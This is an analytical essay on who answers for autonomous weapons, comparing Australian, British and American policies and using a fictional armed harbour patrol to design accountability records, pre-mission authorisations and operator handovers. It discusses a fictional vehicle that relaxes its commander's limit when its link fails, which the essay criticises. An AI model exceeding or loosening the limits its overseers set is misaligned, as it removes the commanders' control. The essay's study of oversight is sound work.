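Some systems change after officials have accepted them. The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* (2026) argues that the Australian policy cannot work for such systems. The author's company develops "cognitive" electromagnetic warfare systems, which detect radio signals, classify them, choose a response such as jamming, and improve with every encounter. Older systems compare signals with a stored library that specialists may update every few months. The models in a cognitive system can change within hours, and they are valuable because they can respond to signals they have never encountered.

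The objection is that the policy requires officials to be able to trace how a system's inputs relate to its outputs, which not even the developers of the leading AI models can do through billions of parameters. Officials would therefore be personally accountable for behaviour they can neither trace nor predict, and the rational response would be to field nothing. The author thinks the harm from fielding nothing is already visible. In a 2025 exercise in Estonia, about ten operators with cheap drones put two NATO battalions out of action in half a day, and the defenders lacked equipment that could find and disrupt the drones' control links. The exercise is good evidence that armies need such equipment, but no evidence that the equipment has to learn in the field.

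The author would base accountability on how rigorously people tested the system and how they organised its supervision, rather than on prediction. The author compares them with soldiers, who are accountable for whether they acted reasonably, not for results they could not have foreseen.

One reply is that traceability can mean recording what a system did without explaining why. A jammer can log the signal it received, the model version it was running and its response. An investigator could use that log to establish what happened and who had allowed that version to run. It is debatable whether such a log satisfies the Australian wording, "function and relationship between inputs and outputs", which must be traceable. The department could settle this by publishing an example.

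An Accountable Officer who has to explain an outcome may have a good explanation, so the objection is also wrong to equate being accountable with being at fault. The policy limits some duties to harm that officials could reasonably anticipate, but its main clause covers "outcomes" without that limit. An officer worried about their career may not find the distinction between accountability and fault reassuring, so the fear of over-caution is fair.

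The proposed alternative also has a weakness. Lundgren and Wood (2026) write in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that systems which learn in real time, and may alter their own program, almost certainly cannot undergo the testing that a weapon needs before a force may use it. They make the point in passing and did not test any systems, but the reasoning is strong, because once the jammer has changed, any earlier test was of a different system. Accountability then has to rest mostly on supervision and on limits that hold whatever the system learns, such as which frequencies it may jam, at what power, in which area and for how long. A named person can set those limits and answer for them.

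The author accepts the strict standard for weapons that kill, and objects mainly to applying it to jammers, whose effects are reversible. This objection about proportion is reasonable, even though a jammer can also cut off civilian communications. Australia already scales its controls to the likely consequences, but it doesn't scale the accountability clause. American policy makes the distinction the author wants in one respect, by exempting autonomous systems from its most senior review when they use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

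A force can also counter over-caution by making people answer for refusals. A US memorandum of September 2026 on drone defences assigns each approval hurdle a responsible owner, a deadline and a route to a higher authority, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. If officials had to explain only their refusals, approval would become the safe choice for them. The record should therefore include a signed reason for every approval and every refusal.

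The harbour boats' guns can kill a fisherman, so the sensible rule is to prevent the software from learning during a patrol. The software officer may install an improved version afterwards, once someone has tested it. Under this rule, all six boats may miss a new kind of attack craft until the next update, and whoever makes the rule is accountable for that as well.

### The Nimrod Review and Britain's duty holders

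In September 2006, a Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all fourteen people on board died. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. It is one of the clearest accounts of how a record with all the right signatures can fail, although the aircraft was not autonomous.

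The Nimrod had a safety case, a set of documents meant to identify its hazards and show that someone had dealt with each. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, prepared it for the Ministry of Defence team in charge of the aircraft. Haddon-Cave found that the company had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified, and had not made this plain when it presented the work as complete. QinetiQ, a company hired as independent adviser, supported the work without reading the reports. The leader of the ministry's team had delegated the project to a relatively junior person and supervised it too little. A competent safety case should have caught the danger that destroyed the aircraft.

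Each of the three organisations could point to the others: the manufacturer to the customer that had accepted its work, the customer to its independent adviser, and the adviser to the manufacturer's reports. Haddon-Cave also criticised years of reorganisation and cost-cutting that had made it unclear who was in charge of keeping military aircraft safe.

The reforms that followed created duty holders, commanders who are personally accountable for the risk to life from the flying they control. They are appointed at three levels, from the head of the service down to, typically, the commander of an air station, and each receives a formal letter of appointment. They must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable and stop the flying if the risk remains intolerable. A duty holder who lacks the money or the power to reduce a risk refers it to the level above.

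The remedy addresses the fault by giving the person who answers for the danger the authority to ground the aircraft. Australia's Accountable Officer works on the programme side, close to the contracts and tests, while a British duty holder works on the operating side, close to the crews. The harbour patrol needs someone in each position, because answering for a software fault is different from answering for the decision to sail with it.

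A letter of appointment proves only that someone took the post. It would not have shown that most of the Nimrod's hazards were open or unclassified. The new holder also has to sign the list of open hazards for the record to show this. The Australian policy comes close to requiring this by making officers document and accept risks.

JSP 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI, requires the main organisations within British defence to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who oversees whether the organisation's AI work follows the ministry's ethical principles. The appointment is useful because AI projects can otherwise start in many parts of a large ministry with nobody senior obliged to check them. But the officer is appointed for an organisation rather than a particular machine, and may oversee dozens of projects. He or she can answer for whether the boats went through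 the right process, but the record needs at least one other name against the software version that boat 4 was running at ten past two.

### American approvals and the missing update

The United States emphasises approvals by senior offices. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, provides the American definition of an autonomous weapon. The department first issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Its stated aim is to minimise failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target.

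Unless an exemption applies, three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before its formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The same officials must approve it again before operational use, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. Each review covers seven points, including whether commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. A later version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets differ so much that the old approval no longer covers it. The deputy secretary may waive these requirements if there is an urgent military need.

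The directive assigns these duties to offices rather than named people, so the assignments stay current when people change jobs. An inquiry can usually work out who held the office on the day of the approval. But the directive has no equivalent of the Australian transfer, in which one person tells the next about the risks and both document the change. The word "accountability" does not appear in the body of the directive. The nearest equivalent is a principle that personnel remain "responsible for the development, deployment, and use of AI capabilities", where "responsible" seems to mean accountable.

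The directive does not require the senior review for weapons that operators supervise and that defend installations with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, provided the targets are equipment. The harbour patrol's boats might qualify in supervised mode, although lawyers could dispute whether a target boat with a crew counts as equipment. In independent mode nobody supervises the patrol's boats, so they would need approval from three of the department's most senior officials. Officials must document any finding that an exemption applies, and combatant commanders must ensure that nobody uses the weapon outside the exemption without specific approval. An accountability record should therefore state which modes the approval covers, and the commander should be able to see this before she changes modes.

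In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, the president ordered the department to update this version of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review the directive every year. No updated directive appears to have become public by early December. Lundgren and Wood, in a draft dated 3 November, still quote the 2023 definition as the American one. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on the department's plans for autonomous forces on 2 December and did not mention a new directive. Neither source set out to establish whether the directive had been updated, and the department may have issued an update without publishing it. Readers whose work depends on the directive can check the department's own list of current directives and, until then, treat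 the 2023 text as the latest public version.

The memorandum gives some idea of what an update might contain. Under its "Accountability" clause, commanders, directors and heads of agencies remain "responsible and accountable" at every level of command. The obligations in that clause concern free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and privacy, and it does not specify who is accountable when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* observes that the memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. The memorandum defines that chain as the succession of people who exercise authority, direction and control, but the definition does not mention accountability for the results.

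The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system on which forces depend without the government's knowledge and approval. If the department applied this to the harbour boats, an official would have to approve any material change to boat 4's software before the supplier could send it, and the accountability record could name that official.

The yearly review is also new. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes that the directive has never before had a fixed revision cycle. Frequent revision could keep the rules up to date with the technology, but an approval from one year may rest on rules that have changed by the next. Each entry in a record should therefore cite the version of the rules under which the person accepted it. A week after the memorandum, US senator Gallego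 (2026) asked the defence secretary how the department would reduce the risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the human judgement of commanders and operators.

A planned reorganisation may unsettle the American arrangement further. Vincent reports that the department plans to gather its scattered drone programmes under a single Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin operating by October 2027. Under the planning memo, the secretary would delegate the authorities available if Congress does not pass the necessary laws. The current directive makes the heads of the services, the commander of special operations and the directors of agencies responsible for design, testing and training. Someone will have to decide which of those duties the new command takes over, and on what date. Haddon-Cave's account of reorganisation is a reason to put that decision in writing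 before the command takes over its first weapon.

### Following a decision through the life cycle

Lists of posts and approvals show who was in charge at each stage, but they can miss how a single decision passes through several stages and involves different people at each. An engineering group within IEEE, a professional association that also publishes technical standards, focuses on the decisions instead. IEEE's *A Framework for Human Decision-Making* (2024) is a 63-page white paper for people who make decisions about autonomous systems in defence. It aims to identify the technical considerations they need to meet legal requirements, guide ethical discussion, and determine human responsibility and accountability across the life cycle.

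The boats' ten-second warning shows why this is useful. A designer chose ten seconds. A tester had to find out whether an operator with three boats can read a warning, look at the camera image and decide in that time. A purchasing official accepted the result. The commander relied on the warning by choosing supervised mode, and the west operator had to act within the ten seconds. A list of posts would show these five people as unrelated entries. If the navy records the decision instead, all five are listed in order under the ten-second limit, with what each of them knew about it. An inquiry can then see whether the tester ever tried two warnings at once, and whether the commander knew if that had been tested.

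The framework is a white paper, not a standard, so it binds nobody. IEEE lists no active standards or standards projects from the group that wrote it. A navy can use the method without claiming to comply with a standard.

In *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality*, Kuwali, a brigadier general and legal scholar, describes a similar idea called a "chain of responsibility", using "responsibility" to mean accountability. He would map design, manufacture, programming, deployment, activation and command authorisation, and assign accountability at each stage. He would also require logs of design, programming, testing, deployment and operational decisions. The map is a good way to check that no stage is missing, but not every stage on it transfers accountability, and activation is one that does not.

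The same approach can cover the writing of the software. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, Pentagon guidance that took effect in September 2026 keeps developers "fully accountable" for code they produce with AI tools. People must review and approve any changes made with these tools to functions critical to safety or security. Development teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. If an AI tool wrote the part of the boats' software that distinguishes trawlers from attack craft, such a record would lead an inquiry to the developers who accepted the code.

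### An accountability record for the harbour patrol

The harbour navy can combine these ideas in a single record. The idea of a named person and a documented transfer comes from Australia, authority over the operation comes from the duty holders, and the limits of approval come from the American directive. The entries below show the record at half past midnight on 15 October, shortly after the change of command and well before anyone hands over boat 4.

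| Person | Scope | Start | Act that ends it | Evidence of acceptance | Deputy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Captain Holt, capability official | Whether the six boats are fit for harbour patrols, given their known faults | 3 March, on signing for the boats | A successor signs for the boats, or the navy completes their withdrawal | Signature on the list of open faults and approved modes | Commander Teale |
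| Lieutenant Rask, software officer | Which version and settings the boats run, and whether existing tests cover them | 14 October, 16:00, on approving the new version | A successor signs for the installed version | Signature on the version number and test report | Lieutenant Amsel |
| Lieutenant Doyle, planner | The patrol zone and the list of targets | 14 October, 18:00, on issuing the plan | Another planner issues a replacement, or the patrol ends | Signature on the plan and its chart | Lieutenant Marsh |
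| Commander Ferris, staff officer | Verifying and approving the list of targets | 14 October, 19:00, on approving it | Another officer approves a new list, or the patrol ends | Signature, with the intelligence reports consulted | Commander Teale |
| Commander Pryce, patrol commander | Whether the patrol continues, in which mode, and when it ends | 15 October, 00:00, on relieving the previous commander | Another commander relieves her, or all boats are back and locked | Entry by both commanders in the log, after a briefing on faults and modes | Lieutenant Commander Sorley |
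| Petty Officer Lunn, east operator | Supervising boats 4, 5 and 6 | 14 October, 22:00 | Another operator accepts the boat | Console log and spoken confirmation | Petty Officer Vass |
| Petty Officer Vass, west operator | Supervising boats 1, 2 and 3 | 14 October, 22:00 | Another operator accepts the boat | Console log and spoken confirmation | Petty Officer Lunn |

People are most likely to write the scope column badly. A good scope describes a decision the person can make. "Software" would be too vague for Rask, because it could mean writing the code, buying it, testing it or only loading it. Doyle's scope is precise enough that the navy could also load it onto the boats as a machine-readable plan, with the zone and the targets as limits that the software checks.

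Each entry ends with an act, usually someone else's acceptance. Holt remains accountable until a successor has signed, even after he packs his office, so if the successor arrives late, Holt or his deputy is still in charge of the file. Closed entries stay in the record. The commander who left at midnight is still accountable for having chosen supervised mode, and an inquiry has to be able to find that choice.

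The evidence should show what each person knew when they accepted accountability. Rask signs a version number and a test report, so he can't later claim that he approved a different version. If the report covers only daylight trials, his signature also shows that he relied on them when he sent the boats out at night. The patrol commander has to hear about the open faults before her relief is complete. The record of that briefing needs only its time, its contents and the names of those present.

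Sorley, the deputy, becomes accountable for the patrol in place of Pryce only when he takes it over, and the record should specify which act counts as taking over. The navy might rule that he takes over when Pryce tells him to or when she has failed to answer two calls, and that he must announce it to both operators. The operators are each other's deputies, so if Lunn falls ill, Vass must supervise all six boats and may still have only ten seconds for each warning. The testers need to establish whether anyone can do that. If nobody can, the entry should require the commander to call boats home.

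When the navy withdraws the boats, Holt's last task is to document who disabled the guns, who removed the software and who keeps the logs. The Australian policy rightly extends to decommissioning. A dead fisherman's family may bring a claim years after the boats are scrapped, and by then the closed entries may be the only way to find the people who made the decisions.

### Two names, no name, and a name without authority

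An early draft of this record might have assigned "testing after updates" to both Holt and Rask. Holt assumes that Rask arranges the tests, because Rask chooses the version. Rask assumes that Holt's office arranges them, because it keeps the test reports. On the afternoon of 14 October, the new version goes out, and nobody has tested it on small trawlers. The Nimrod's three organisations relied on one another in much the same way. The navy fixes the record by splitting the task, so that Rask decides whether the tests cover the version and Holt decides whether the boats remain fit for use.

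Doyle and Ferris can both answer for the same target list because Doyle writes it and Ferris verifies it. It can also be acceptable for several people to check the same thing. The three American approvers work through the same list, but the weapon stays out of service unless all three approve. A duty to test that two people share has no such safeguard, so the weapon sails untested if neither of them acts.

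An entry can also have no name. An official may leave on a Friday, with the successor arriving three weeks later. If accountability continues until someone else accepts it, the outgoing official covers those weeks, provided they can still be reached and still have the authority to act. Otherwise the deputy has to sign for the interval. A gap in scope is harder to see. On a foggy night, someone connects the harbour authority's shore radar to the boats, and no entry in the record covers whether its data are good enough to identify a target. The rule should be that nobody connects a new source until a named person has accepted accountability for its quality, and that Pryce decides whether to use it. Assigning everything left over to Pryce would not solve the problem, because she may know nothing about the radar.

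The hardest fault to spot is an entry that names someone who had no authority over the decision, because the record looks complete. Suppose the record lists Pryce as accountable for the effects of new software, although an official ashore decides on every update and she cannot refuse one. A reviewer can test the entry by asking what order Pryce could have given to prevent the harm after she took over at midnight. She could not have restored the old version, but if someone had told her that the tests were incomplete, she could have switched the boats to approval mode or called them home. She can therefore be held accountable for continuing the patrol with the new version only if the briefing gave her reason to doubt it. The entry for the installation should name the official ashore.

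## Authorising a machine to act before the mission begins

If boat 4 fires in independent mode at two in the morning with the radio link down, an inquiry may use the accountability record to trace the shot to a plan that someone signed the previous afternoon. It is fair to blame that person only if they had a real chance, before signing, to think through what the boat might meet.

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, examines why people struggle to do that thinking during the operation. Some machines are too fast to follow or too many to watch, and others, like an underwater vehicle crossing deep ocean at a few knots, act so slowly that nobody can keep paying attention. Devitt expects people to lose their sense of being in charge of both very fast and very slow machines. With the fast ones, they may avoid stepping in even when things go badly, for fear of taking the blame.

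Soldiers and pilots can practise a response until it becomes quick, but Devitt argues that practice does not speed up slow, deliberate reasoning in the same way. Judging whether the likely harm to civilians would be excessive often takes that kind of reasoning, so if there will be no time for it during the patrol, somebody has to do it beforehand.

### What American doctrine expects

The United States may face this problem more often. In April 2026, the Pentagon approved, without announcing it, a revised doctrine on joint targeting, the procedure its forces use to determine what to fire at. Bloomberg reviewed the text and described it in June, in a report that NDTV carried. The doctrine describes current systems as ones in which "a human initiates actions", and anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". On the harbour patrol, that would be roughly the step from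 approval mode to supervised mode. Another passage extends to independent mode, suggesting that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is consistent with the doctrine, because the passages about AI initiating actions come from a chapter on the future. The official did not define "critical", and the statement about AI does not cover older automatic guns such as Phalanx, which select targets without AI.

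The doctrine changes little about accountability. Commanders "are responsible for the priorities, effects, and timing" in their area whatever automated tool they use, and "responsible" here seems to mean accountable. The doctrine also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI, but it contains none. A commander would have to answer for an attack that software initiated, even though guidance on what she should have settled beforehand is still missing. Public knowledge of the text comes from Bloomberg's reading of it, since the newest public edition dates from 2018.

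### Devitt's advance control directive

Devitt proposes that commanders settle these matters in an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directives used in hospitals. In an advance care directive, a patient states which treatments they would want or refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves. These documents emerged in the 1970s, when patients sought to avoid unwanted tube feeding or resuscitation near the end of life. They are relevant to autonomous weapons because a person makes a decision that others act on later, and that person remains responsible for the consequences, which may include death.

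Long before anyone signs, the commander sits down with lawyers, operational and technical experts, and specialists in simulation and decision-making to run the machine through scenarios at a speed that people can follow. They slow down a fast system so that they can examine each decision, and speed up a slow one so that they can judge its behaviour as a whole. For a large group of machines, they run many simulations at full speed with different risks and study the spread of results. If boat 4 takes forty seconds from detecting a craft to firing, a replay at a tenth of the speed lasts almost seven minutes, and the commander can say at each step whether she would want the boat to continue.

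The commander also has to learn how the machine reaches its decisions, what back-up systems it has and what makes it halt. She needs some skill with probabilities. In Devitt's example, a sensor reports with 95 per cent confidence that it has found an enemy truck. That figure measures how well the image fits the model, and an enemy can produce the same reading with wheels cut out of cardboard. The commander therefore needs to rehearse with bad information as well as good. She could do so with a tool like the experimental wargame simulator add-on Devitt describes, which corrupts sensor readings and delays messages so that subordinates carry out orders their commander did not intend. The add-on needs more development before it can be formally verified.

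The planning has to cover what the machine will leave undone. Devitt imagines an autonomous vessel that passes a stranded boat carrying citizens of the vessel's own country. The vessel could help, but doing so might reveal its position. If the directive doesn't cover this case and the vessel sails on by default, the commander is accountable for that omission too.

The directive itself would record, among other things:

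- what the machine can do, where it is vulnerable, and in what terrain and weather it works
- which missions the commander authorises, within what limits and under what law
- the commander's goals and the risks she is prepared to accept
- which functions the manufacturer designed, which behaviours the commander authorised, and what any subordinates nearby must watch or stop
- how people will recover a damaged machine, and what it must log for a later review

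The distinction between the functions the manufacturer built and the actions the commander authorised helps an inquiry most. If boat 4 misidentifies a trawler, the inquiry can start by asking whether the fault lay in how the boat identifies craft or in what the commander allowed it to attack.

The commander who prepares the directive signs it and must know the machine intimately. Devitt suggests that a more senior commander, who may oversee several such machines, should understand the main decision points in each directive and accept ultimate responsibility for deploying the machines. Devitt decides against making a whole team jointly responsible, even though the time available for planning would in principle allow it, because other states can judge the legitimacy of an attack only if specific people answer for it.

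Devitt proposes this method but does not test it or conclude that any particular weapon is acceptable. Devitt argues that if a force is justified in using an autonomous weapon, it ought to have a directive that sets out the justification.

### Patients consent, but fishermen do not

Devitt acknowledges that advance care directives have a discouraging record in medicine. They have had some use, for instance with dementia patients and elderly patients in New York during the COVID-19 pandemic. But Devitt cites a 2020 review by Morrison for extensive evidence that they have failed to improve the outcomes that matter. Clinical conditions change quickly near the end of life, and few conversations are detailed enough to cover what actually happens.

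Devitt replies that people can limit a machine in ways they cannot limit an illness, and that the machine will not depart from what they agreed. This is only partly reassuring, because if a directive fails when events differ from what its author imagined, a machine that follows it faithfully will make things worse. In Devitt's own military example, Goose Green in the Falklands War, a detailed phased plan nearly led British forces to disaster. The remedy is a narrow directive that covers a few situations the commander has rehearsed, with a machine that stops in all others.

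Consent is a bigger difficulty, because a patient who refuses resuscitation accepts a risk to her own life, while a commander who signs for boat 4 imposes a risk on fishermen who have never heard of the directive. Devitt considers a related objection, that commanders who are in no danger may take less care, and replies that they risk legal liability and moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something wrong. That is a fair answer to the worry about care, but it does not address consent. A hospital honours even an unwise refusal because the life at stake is the patient's own, but nobody should honour an unwise attack order merely because the commander meant it. Her signature shows who decided, but whether the attack was permissible depends on the law of war.

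The gun should also stay locked in any situation the commander's directive doesn't cover. This reverses the default for care directives, which mostly list what doctors should withhold, so doctors generally treat when a directive doesn't address the situation.

The standard of information does carry over. A care directive loses validity if doctors misled the patient or left out something important, and it carries more legal weight after sustained discussions with experts than after a single conversation. Devitt applies the same test to commanders, arguing that a commander who received partial information to suit somebody's agenda did not decide freely enough to be morally responsible for her decision. The people who withheld the information should answer for that. Commanders who never asked an obvious question have a much weaker excuse.

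### Commanding a machine by intent

In *Meaningful Human Command* (April 2026), Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues gave Devitt's phrase another meaning. They start from mission command, a practice with Prussian roots that NATO has adopted. The commander states the purpose, the desired result and the limits, and leaves the method to subordinates. They would extend this to machines, so that a machine would act within the commander's intent and could divide its task and pass the parts to other machines. They object to "meaningful human control", which they take to mean direct oversight with the ability to intervene. Such oversight, they argue, needs a radio link that an enemy can jam and gives up the speed that makes autonomy attractive.

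Devitt wants the commander to work through scenarios and authorise actions in them. Hepworth and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to predict what the machine will do in every circumstance. They would shape its choices through constraints and preferences, train it with the people it serves, and rely on the controls and norms of the whole team. After an accident under Devitt's scheme, an inquiry could compare what the machine did with what the directive allowed. Under Hepworth and colleagues' scheme, somebody would also have to judge whether the action served the commander's purpose, and honest officers might disagree about that.

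They illustrate the idea with a fictional ground vehicle that evacuates an unconscious soldier. The commander chooses a partly concealed route, puts concealment ahead of speed, and orders the vehicle to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, which does not get through, and takes the detour at once. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

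Hepworth and colleagues count this as mission command working as it should, and for an ambulance they may be right. But a limit does little to constrain a machine that can relax it whenever the radio fails, and approval for the detour came only afterwards. Had the detour led into an ambush, the commander would have had to answer for an order that did not specify what to do without a link, and the developers for software that loosens its own limits when it loses contact. If boat 4 left its zone by 7 per cent to protect a tanker, it would be firing where nobody had authorised it to. An order to an armed machine should therefore separate what the machine may trade off, such as speed, route and fuel, from what it may never exceed, such as area, period and targets.

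The evidence for the proposal is thin. Bunker had earlier reached mixed conclusions about whether machines could work with shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative. Hepworth and colleagues answer yes on all four, with qualifications on some, based largely on a story they wrote. They also acknowledge that researchers have neither defined nor measured what it would mean for a machine to understand a mission. A commander who tells a boat to "protect the tanker" cannot yet verify that its software represents those words as she means them.

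A navy that adopts their approach to accountability should record the commander's name alongside the unit's. In one passage, they want to ensure accountability "at the gestalt level of a military unit", meaning the unit as a whole. In another, they write that humans retain accountability throughout. A navy can retrain a unit or break it up, but a war crimes court needs a person to try, and each member of a patrol can say that the patrol decided. The two passages are consistent if the unit provides the training and the checks while its commander answers for the result. Australian doctrine, which they quote, supports this reading because it lists accountability among the things a commander has.

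### A mission plan that software can check

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a way to build such limits into the machine. Its Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) is mainly for AI agents that do business on behalf of companies, but it includes a scheme for military plans. A planner writes an operation order in the usual format and adds, next to a paragraph of the order, a rule that software can evaluate. The rule states a condition, what the machine may or may not do, and whom it must notify. When an officer approves the plan, the system records that officer as the person who set its scope. Before the machine acts, a checking component compares each proposed action with the rules and can allow it, refuse it or refer it to a named person.

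The example is a fictional rescue drone in the mountains, where everyone expects the radio link to drop. Four of the rules run on a chip inside the drone, which blocks any manoeuvre that breaks them, with or without a link. Two more run on the supervising system, which applies them to the drone's records once contact returns. If the commander withdraws the drone's authority while it is behind a mountain, the order takes effect only when the link comes back. Until then, the drone's authority lapses only if it reaches the limits set in the plan.

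AULA also covers groups of machines. A machine that assigns work to another passes on a digital credential, which can never carry more authority than the assigning machine has. The Accountable Officer stays on record at the top of the chain of delegation, so if the lead machine is lost, the record still connects every other machine to a commander. Withdrawing the lead machine's authority cancels all the credentials derived from it, although a machine out of contact will not receive the cancellation until later. The plan can also limit how many copies of itself a piece of software may make, and require it to register each one.

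Blycha and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. A rule written in advance can omit something important, which leaves the machine unconstrained on that point. The commander and the legal officer still have to tell civilians from combatants and weigh harm against military advantage. The weapon still needs its own legal review. A person can also approve a plan without thinking about it, and the system records that approval without making it any more considered.

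AULA is a proposal with no field trial to support it. A simulation comparing the harm caused by AI agents with and without it is under way, but the authors have yet to report results. They describe their statements that AULA would prevent certain failures as design claims that still need a formal specification and an analysis of possible attacks. They have also left lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. A navy can adopt the underlying practices, such as pairing each order with a testable rule and setting limits that apply without radio contact, but it would have to show for itself that its boats comply with those rules and limits.

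### An authorisation for three boats

On 20 October, the harbour navy receives intelligence warnings of a night attack by uncrewed boats packed with explosives, probably with jamming. Commander Pryce wants boats 4, 5 and 6 in independent mode in the outer basin, where a tanker is moored. The other three will stay in supervised mode near the fishing quay. Captain Holt confirms that his approval covers independent mode. Pryce spends the afternoon replaying encounters at reduced speed with the planner, the software officer and a lawyer, and then signs.

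| Term | What Pryce authorises | Who answers for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Area | The outer basin, at least 500 metres from the fishing channel | Doyle for drawing it; Pryce for accepting it |
| Period | 23:00 to 03:00 | Pryce |
| Permitted targets | Craft that match the listed explosive boat, show no crew, and head for the tanker at more than 20 knots | Doyle for the description; Ferris for verifying it |
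| Number of attacks | One for each boat | Pryce |
| Conditions for lapse | The period ends; the boat leaves the area; its position is uncertain by more than 50 metres; fog blinds its cameras; it has heard nothing from shore for 15 minutes | Pryce for the limits; Rask for confirming that the installed software obeys them |
| After a lapse | The gun locks, and the boat goes to a waiting point and shows a light | Pryce |

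Some of these terms exist because the boats may lose contact with each other as well as with the shore. Pryce will accept three attacks in total. If she gave each boat permission for three, boats that couldn't count each other's shots might make nine, so she gives each boat permission for one. The condition about position matters because a boat that doesn't know where it is can't stay inside an area. When a boat's permission lapses and its gun locks, only Pryce can authorise that boat again.

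The guns lock fifteen minutes after the last message from shore, a limit worked out from a chart. The nearest lifeboat station is eight nautical miles away, and its boat travels at 24 knots, so it can reach the basin in twenty minutes. At night, the cameras might miss its crew, so the guns need to lock before it arrives. The link could fail just before Pryce sends an order to hold fire, and the guns would then take up to fifteen minutes to lock. That leaves five minutes after the lifeboat sets out for the coastguard to telephone Pryce and for her to send the order.

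An enemy can now disarm all three boats by jamming them for a quarter of an hour, which defeats much of the purpose of independent mode. Pryce could set the limit at an hour if she found another way to protect the lifeboat, for example by agreeing with the station that its crew will wait outside the basin until a navy launch escorts them in. Otherwise, she has to accept the shorter limit and post a crewed patrol boat near the tanker. Either choice carries a risk, and she should record her reasons for the one she makes.

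At 1:10, a ferry runs aground beyond the basin, and the lifeboat sets out at 1:12. If the link is working, Pryce must suspend the authorisation as soon as she hears, and she is accountable for any delay. If the link failed at 1:05, no order will get through, but the guns lock at 1:20, twelve minutes before the lifeboat can arrive. She should still radio the lifeboat to stay clear, because a lock can fail.

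Suppose Pryce had set the limit at an hour without any agreement, and boat 4 fires on the lifeboat at 01:32. She could not stop it at that moment, but she would still answer for choosing an hour, since the lifeboat station was on the chart when she signed. If the coastguard had warned Ferris at eight in the evening of a rescue exercise in the basin and he had told no one, he would answer for withholding the warning, and Pryce would answer for any failure to ask about expected traffic.

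Even careful planning will miss some cases. A smuggler might race through the closed basin without lights, lying flat in a boat of the listed type. Pryce would still have to explain the limits she set, but her explanation might well be good enough, and then the responsibility gap would remain.

A handover between people ashore also affects who is accountable. If Sorley relieves Pryce at two o'clock while boat 5 is out of contact, he takes over an authorisation he did not write and cannot yet withdraw. Pryce still answers for its terms, but Sorley is now accountable for how he uses the means he has, such as warning ships away from the basin, and for whether he renews the authorisation or lets it lapse once contact returns. Before he accepts the patrol, he needs to know which boats are silent and exactly when each gun will lock.

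## Handing over control during the operation

Sorley depends on Pryce for the information he needs about the silent boats. A handover, the procedure by which one person takes over control or a post from another, therefore has to pass on information as well as control. It also has to make clear exactly when the change happened, because boat 4 keeps moving while two people work out who controls it.

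### Five steps, and what is uncertain without them

Suppose Lunn, the east operator, wants to pass boat 4 to Vass at the west station. In a complete handover, he offers her the boat and briefs her on its state, she accepts it, he confirms that he heard her, and the console logs the time.

The offer shows Vass that Lunn means to hand over the boat. If boat 4 appears among her boats without one, she can't tell whether Lunn meant to transfer it, pressed the wrong key, or still thinks he controls it. If he still thinks he controls it, he will keep sending it commands and wonder why it doesn't respond.

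The briefing should cover the boat's mode, its course, the craft near it, any faults, and any order that still applies. If Lunn skips it, both operators know that Vass controls boat 4, but she doesn't know the boat's situation. She may spend her first seconds in control trying to identify a craft that Lunn identified as a pilot boat ten minutes earlier. If boat 4 then fires on the pilot boat, an inquiry will struggle to determine how much was Vass's mistake and how much was due to Lunn's failure to brief her.

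Under the navy's rule, accountability for supervising the boat passes from Lunn to Vass only when she accepts it. Lunn's offer isn't enough, because Vass may be talking on another channel and miss it. "Okay" is a poor acceptance, since it may only mean that she heard him, whereas "I have boat 4" names the person and the boat. She must also be free to refuse, for instance while she is dealing with a warning from boat 2.

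If Lunn doesn't reply "You have boat 4", Vass can't be sure that he has given up control, and she may hesitate to press the stop button. Having to reply also gives him a chance to correct her before he turns away if she says "I have boat 5" by mistake.

The log is for people outside the conversation, such as Pryce, the next watch and any inquiry. A console can record a key press to a fraction of a second, but it can't record what Lunn told Vass, so the navy should keep the radio recording too. Its orders should also say which moment counts as the handover if Vass speaks three seconds before she presses "accept". The key press is the better choice, provided it also moves the stop button to her console.

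### What pilots, watch officers and air controllers do

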